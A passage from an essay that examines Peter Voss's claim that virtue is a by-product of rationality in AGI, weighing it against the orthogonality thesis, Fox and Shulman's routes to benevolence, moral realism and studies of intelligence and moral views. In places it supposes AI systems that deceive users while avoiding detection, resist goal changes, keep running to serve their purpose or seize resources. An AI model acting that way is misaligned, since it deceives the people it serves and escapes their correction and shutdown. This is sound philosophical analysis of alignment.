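Voss can escape the difficulty if an AGI gets its values from somewhere other than its own survival. He clearly endorses one such source, its designers. In the lecture he said that an AGI would have no agenda of doing something with its life "unless you specifically design it to do so", and that there was little reason to want a machine with such an agenda, because "We want them to do things for us."

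This works, but it changes the argument. The machine's goodness now comes from its designers, and its rationality only makes it better at whatever they chose. Yudkowsky's lecture that day was about the designers' responsibility. He argued that they have more power over a new mind than parents have over a child, and ought to do better than parents can. Giving a machine a purpose also gives it a reason to stay on, even without a survival instinct. An AGI whose purpose is to run a hospital well, for example, can't do so after someone has switched it off. Voss's lecture doesn't deal with this possibility.

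He also endorses taking values from users, at least for personal assistants, as the phrase "your agenda" shows. But a machine with only its user's values is as good or bad as the user, which is the case he found frightening. He could reply that the machine's advice will improve the user. The user would then choose the aims and the machine would provide the judgement, which should help well-meaning people who plan badly but would do nothing about people who mean harm.

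A third possibility is that reason and virtue are connected in a looser way that doesn't depend on the machine having a life to protect. Voss never spelled this out, so what follows is a reconstruction. His word "by-product" suggests that honesty follows from clear thinking, whatever the thinker wants. This is partly right, because a good reasoner must not deceive itself. But it can still deceive others, just as a good poker player keeps an accurate account of her own cards while misleading everyone else at the table.

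An article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) weakens the connection in a different way. Its author agrees with most of Rand's principles but thinks she was wrong about the robot. Even if it could never die, it might paint, compose or play games for the satisfaction of seeing its ideas take shape. This is a good correction to Rand, since people do all these things without thinking about death. But the article's robot thinks like a human and differs from people only in being durable. Voss's AGI lacks the desires that evolution gave to human beings, so its designers would have to give it such interests, and an interest in painting would not in itself give it goodwill towards anyone.

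The claim about advice holds up better. If Rand's ethics is sound, it is knowledge about what human beings need, and an AGI could learn it and pass it on without having a life of its own at stake, much as a vet can know what horses need without sharing those needs. The speaker on The Troubadour Podcast who expected an AGI to arrive at Objectivist principles by itself could be right even if the machine never lived by them.

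## Does better reasoning bring better conduct?

AI researchers use the word "alignment" for the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want. The technology blogger Brian Wang has reported that Voss called this problem "bogus". Voss said more in Boom Room's interview *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, apparently from 2026, judging by the models its hosts mention. One host asked about chatbots whose users had committed suicide or violent crimes. Voss replied that such problems arise because the systems "are not smart enough". He said that they only predict the next word and that their makers optimise them to be engaging and agreeable, so they will go along with a user who talks of killing himself. He called the alignment issue a by-product of unintelligent, badly designed technology.

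Those are two different faults, and better reasoning corrects only the first. In the same answer, Voss said that designers must train an AGI to value human flourishing and to conduct every conversation with that in mind, as a good nanny would. In 2005 he had expected the virtues to come with rationality. If designers have to train in the most important value, they can also fail to do so or train in a different one, which is the problem alignment researchers work on.

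### Mistakes and crimes

On The Virtual CISO Podcast (2023), the host John Verry asked Voss what would prevent a human-level AI from becoming evil. Voss answered by explaining why people do wrong, using the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 as his example. He said people were angry and wanted to hit somebody, accepted thin information about weapons of mass destruction, and didn't think through whether a war would give them the results they wanted. An AI would have no such anger, Voss said, and would do fewer stupid things because it would gather information and reason better.

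Voss proposed calling bad conduct "counterproductive" to keep the discussion neutral, but the word isn't neutral. A counterproductive act defeats the aims of the person who does it, and better reasoning helps people avoid that. The word leaves out people who do wrong and get what they wanted. The hijackers, for example, took flying lessons, chose their flights and kept their plan secret for many months. Voss could reply that they held false religious beliefs, which a better reasoner would have dropped. That may be true of them, but an atheist with the same hatred could have carried out the same attack.

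Voss's other example was an Alexa speaker that listened in on private conversations. He said a smarter device would have known which conversations were relevant. This is a good explanation if the device listened by accident. But if the manufacturer had wanted to spy on its customers, a smarter device would have been better at picking out the conversations worth recording. Voss also told Verry that half-intelligent systems can do only limited damage, because programs are brittle and soon get stuck. More intelligence would remove that protection, so his argument requires intelligence to provide a better one.

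### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, a goal pursued for its own sake. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a slightly narrower version, in which intelligence means efficiency at achieving goals in varied situations. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. A machine that wants to become less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is will achieve little, but these exceptions don't rule out an intelligent machine that commits fraud.

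The thesis is almost trivially true of some AI designs, because they keep the goal separate from the planning. Suppose a program sends ambulances around a city to minimise waiting times. Someone could make it maximise them instead by changing one line. The program would use the same maps, traffic forecasts and search methods, and would be as capable as before.

Brains and neural networks have no such line to change. For these, Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that no efficient system could have certain goals. They must also believe that a society with a million years and vast resources would fail to build an efficient system with such a goal, and that no training could produce one. None of this is credible for a goal like cheating pensioners out of their savings.

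Armstrong makes clear that his argument is about which minds are possible. It counts against Voss's 2005 statement that an AGI "will inherently have" many of the virtues. It doesn't refute Voss's more cautious remark that such a machine may well be benign, since most of the machines people build could be benign even if malign ones are possible. Voss told Verry that companies will want to sell AI assistants and researchers. He imagined a million copies of an AI cancer researcher and asked what drive they would have to take over the world.

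The AI researcher can have a goal without having human drives. Armstrong informally defines a system as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, as any useful cancer researcher must. He adds that more power generally helps an agent, whatever its final goal. The million copies might not seize the world's laboratories, but their lack of lust and anger isn't enough to show that they wouldn't.

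Voss's reply to Bostrom on the podcast was mostly that Bostrom makes a living by telling people how dangerous AI is, while nobody gets paid to criticise him. Even if that is true, it doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, any more than Voss's own business interests support it.

### Three routes to benevolence

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways in which greater intelligence might make a machine kinder. The machine might treat people well because that serves its other goals, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each route insufficient, or unlikely unless designers deliberately prepare for it.

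The first route depends on other people's ability to watch, reward and punish. Lincoln Cannon's *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010) summarises a talk in which Fox pointed out that people may be unable to do this to a superintelligence. LessWrong's *Benevolence*, a wiki entry that Fox helped to edit, adds that kindness is useful to an AGI only while people have roughly as much power as it has. Voss's view makes this route harder still, because he doubts that an AGI would want life or power for itself, and people can hardly threaten it with losing things it doesn't want.

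The second route is common among people. Someone may start being kind to her colleagues to help her career and end up fond of them. The LessWrong entry credits Immanuel Kant with describing this kind of shift, but calls it unlikely in a powerful AGI, because an agent that changes its goals usually becomes less likely to achieve its current ones. A machine whose only goal is to win chess tournaments can foresee that it would win fewer if it came to care about its opponents' feelings, so it has a reason to prevent the change. People make the shift partly because they can't prevent themselves from growing fond of one another.

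Voss needs the third route because an assistant that cares about human welfare for its own sake will keep helping when nobody is watching and when cheating would be safe. In the Boom Room interview, he relies on training to produce this result, which is the kind of deliberate design that Fox and Shulman thought necessary. He therefore agrees with them more than the word "bogus" suggests, and their remaining disagreement is about how hard the training will be.

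Voss thinks it will be manageable. He says his system learns from a few million words instead of trillions, so his staff can choose good material. When a host asked whether bad early experiences might damage the system as they can a small child, he answered that his staff can change the lesson and retrain it in an hour or two at most. They then run more than 20,000 regression tests, which check that a new version still responds at least as well as the old one. This is sensible engineering and looks a lot like alignment work. But a test catches only the failures its author thought of, and Voss originally made the same complaint about ordinary software.

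### The dispute over Friendly AI

Voss had disagreed with Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute, on this question for years. The Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) gave the background to a set of guidelines for AI developers, and Voss wrote an essay on those guidelines. The surviving evidence of his position is second-hand. In May 2003 Durant Schoon, defending the Institute on a mailing list about AGI, named Voss and Ben Goertzel as holding an opposing view.

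Schoon explained that Yudkowsky wanted an AI to understand why its values were good, so that it could work them out again if its circumstances changed or somebody tampered with them. Voss opposed this approach, which seems odd because it relies heavily on reasoning to keep a machine good. Schoon added in a note, however, that the dispute may have been about when to work on friendliness rather than whether to. That would fit Voss's view, since someone who expects a rational machine to be decent anyway has less reason to finish the safety work before building one. Schoon, by contrast, thought that people who couldn't ensure such competence in advance shouldn't try to build a mind at all.

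### The moral realist's reply

Armstrong sets aside the debate over moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Some realists also accept internalism, which holds that anyone who judges an act to be wrong is thereby at least a little motivated not to do it. Together, these views give a direct argument against orthogonality. A superintelligence would discover the moral facts as it discovers other facts, and would then be motivated to act on them. Voss already believes that reason can establish a moral code, and internalism would link knowing that code to following it.

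In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung rejects this argument. He expects that a superintelligent system with goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep those goals, however good it was at moral judgement. He also gives tentative reasons to think orthogonality would hold for systems built with methods like today's, especially reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

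Internalism is the weak point in the argument. The motivation that internalists say comes with a moral judgement may be slight, as when someone who thinks eating meat is wrong feels some reluctance but still orders steak. An internalist can insist that a person who feels no motivation hasn't made a moral judgement. But then a machine could predict perfectly which acts people will call wrong, and use that knowledge to avoid getting caught, without making any moral judgements in this sense.

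Another argument appeals to consistency. Armstrong reports that A. Kornai has used the philosopher Alan Gewirth's work as a starting point for AI morality. Gewirth reasoned that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and some degree of well-being to do so, and must therefore claim a right to them. An agent's only ground for this claim is that it is an agent with purposes. Other agents have the same ground, so it contradicts itself if it denies them the same right. This argument would literally make decency a by-product of rationality, though there is no sign that Voss had it in mind. Its first step fails because an agent can need something without claiming a right to it, as a chess program needs its queen without claiming a right to keep it.

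Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) object that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses two different notions of intelligence. It assumes a machine with general, human-like intelligence, which includes the ability to think about its goals, but orthogonality is plausible only if intelligence means skill at finding means to given goals. They still accept that a badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the standard argument survives.

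Voss has good reason to side with Müller and Cannon, since he regards metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, as essential to general intelligence. But a machine can examine a goal without disapproving of it, because disapproval requires some other value to judge the goal by. A machine whose only goal is to sell insurance could reflect on that goal at length, but it would only have reason to consider whether the goal was helping it sell insurance.

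### Clever people

Armstrong lists famous scientists to suggest that intelligence and ethics vary independently in people. Darwin was humane, Newton was vindictive and Ted Kaczynski mailed bombs. The list shows that brilliant people can be wicked, but not whether they are wicked more or less often than others.

*People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes two studies in which Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates looked for a general link between cognitive ability and moral views among British adults. In the first, 802 people answered a questionnaire on six "moral foundations": care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. About two weeks later, 463 of them took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. For the second study, the researchers published their hypotheses in advance and gave 857 new people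 the questionnaire and the tests in one session.

In both studies, people who scored higher on the reasoning tests endorsed all six foundations less strongly, though the associations were modest. More than 40% of the first sample dropped out before the reasoning tests, which could have distorted the result. The second study did not have this problem and found nearly the same pattern.

A follower of Rand might welcome part of this. Rand had little respect for authority or tribal loyalty, and would have expected clear thinkers to give them up. Proportionality, the idea that people should get what they have earned, is more awkward for her because it is close to her own principle of trading value for value. If better reasoning led people towards her ethics, the most able people should have endorsed proportionality more strongly, but they endorsed it less.

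The studies don't show that clever people behave worse, because the researchers asked people what they valued and didn't observe what they did. Someone who endorses compassion on a questionnaire may not act on it. People with high scores on reasoning tests may simply be warier of sweeping statements, and so may give lukewarm answers about values they do act on. The studies count against the idea that intelligence strengthens moral conviction, but Voss's claim is about conduct.

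He can also say that reasoning tests don't measure rationality. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a review in the *Journal of Intelligence*, gives him some support. It covers research since 1941 and finds recurring faults in how researchers chose their participants and assessed their intelligence. It also discusses the psychologist Keith Stanovich's distinction between the abilities that intelligence tests measure and "mindware", the rules and habits of thought that people have to learn. A clever person can have missing or faulty mindware.

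The review's main example is a medical test that catches 99% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If 2 people in 10,000 have the disease, about 500 healthy people will test positive along with the 2 sick ones, so a positive result means a chance of roughly 1 in 250. Most people guess that it is high. (The review itself says 1 in 500, which rather proves its point about mindware.)

Moral mindware can be faulty too. The review retells the story of Mac, a young man in a juvenile corrections centre who swore at a staff member when she tried to inspect his bag. The bag held photographs of his grandmother, and he assumed the staff member would take them. His peers helped him identify two thinking errors. The first was assuming the worst, which is a mistake about facts and fits Voss's theory. The second was being self-centred, because he hadn't considered her point of view at all. With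 better reasoning he could work out her point of view, but he would still have to care about it.

### Language models, and how to test Voss's claim

Voss agrees that chatbots sometimes behave badly, but he would probably say that their conduct has no bearing on AGI, because language models don't reason in the way that matters. He called them a "dead end" on the interview podcast Keen On America. In his view, general intelligence requires learning continually from a little data, forming abstract concepts and monitoring one's own thinking. He told Intel's InTechnology podcast that language models fall short because developers train them in bulk and then freeze them. They also form concepts by counting which words occur together. He said that one method of representing words as positions in space puts "dog" closer to "cat" than to "puppy", because writers mention dogs and cats together more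 often.

The example is dated because that method gives each word a single fixed position, while current models work out a word's meaning from the sentence around it. It is also harder to claim that language models can't reason now that they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Voss's point about continual learning is stronger, but he doesn't explain why a machine that updates its knowledge every minute should be more honest than one that doesn't. A better grasp of the concept of fraud, for example, is useful for committing fraud as well as for detecting it.

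He also plans to let language models help teach his AGI. He told InTechnology that they could supply much of the common sense it needs, as long as it cross-checks their answers against one another and against other sources. Cross-checking is a good way to catch factual errors, but it is less good at catching a bad value that all the sources share.

Voss has said that he would change his mind about the path to AGI if there were a way to train a model in bulk and then update it in real time, but he doesn't seem to have said what would change his mind about an AGI's morals. He can explain a language model's lies by saying that it isn't intelligent enough, and he could explain an AGI's lies by saying that somebody had designed it badly. Both explanations might be true, but if he accepts both, no machine's misbehaviour could count as evidence against his view.

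His own company could run a fairer test. He says that his staff teach their system in stages, like a child of three, then four, then five, and can retrain it quickly. They could give two copies the same lessons in logic and science, but teach one to value its users' flourishing and the other to value sales. If virtue is a by-product of rationality, the second copy should become more honest as it advances from the level of a five-year-old to that of a graduate, even with customers who will never discover its lies. If Armstrong is right, it will get better at selling without becoming more honest.
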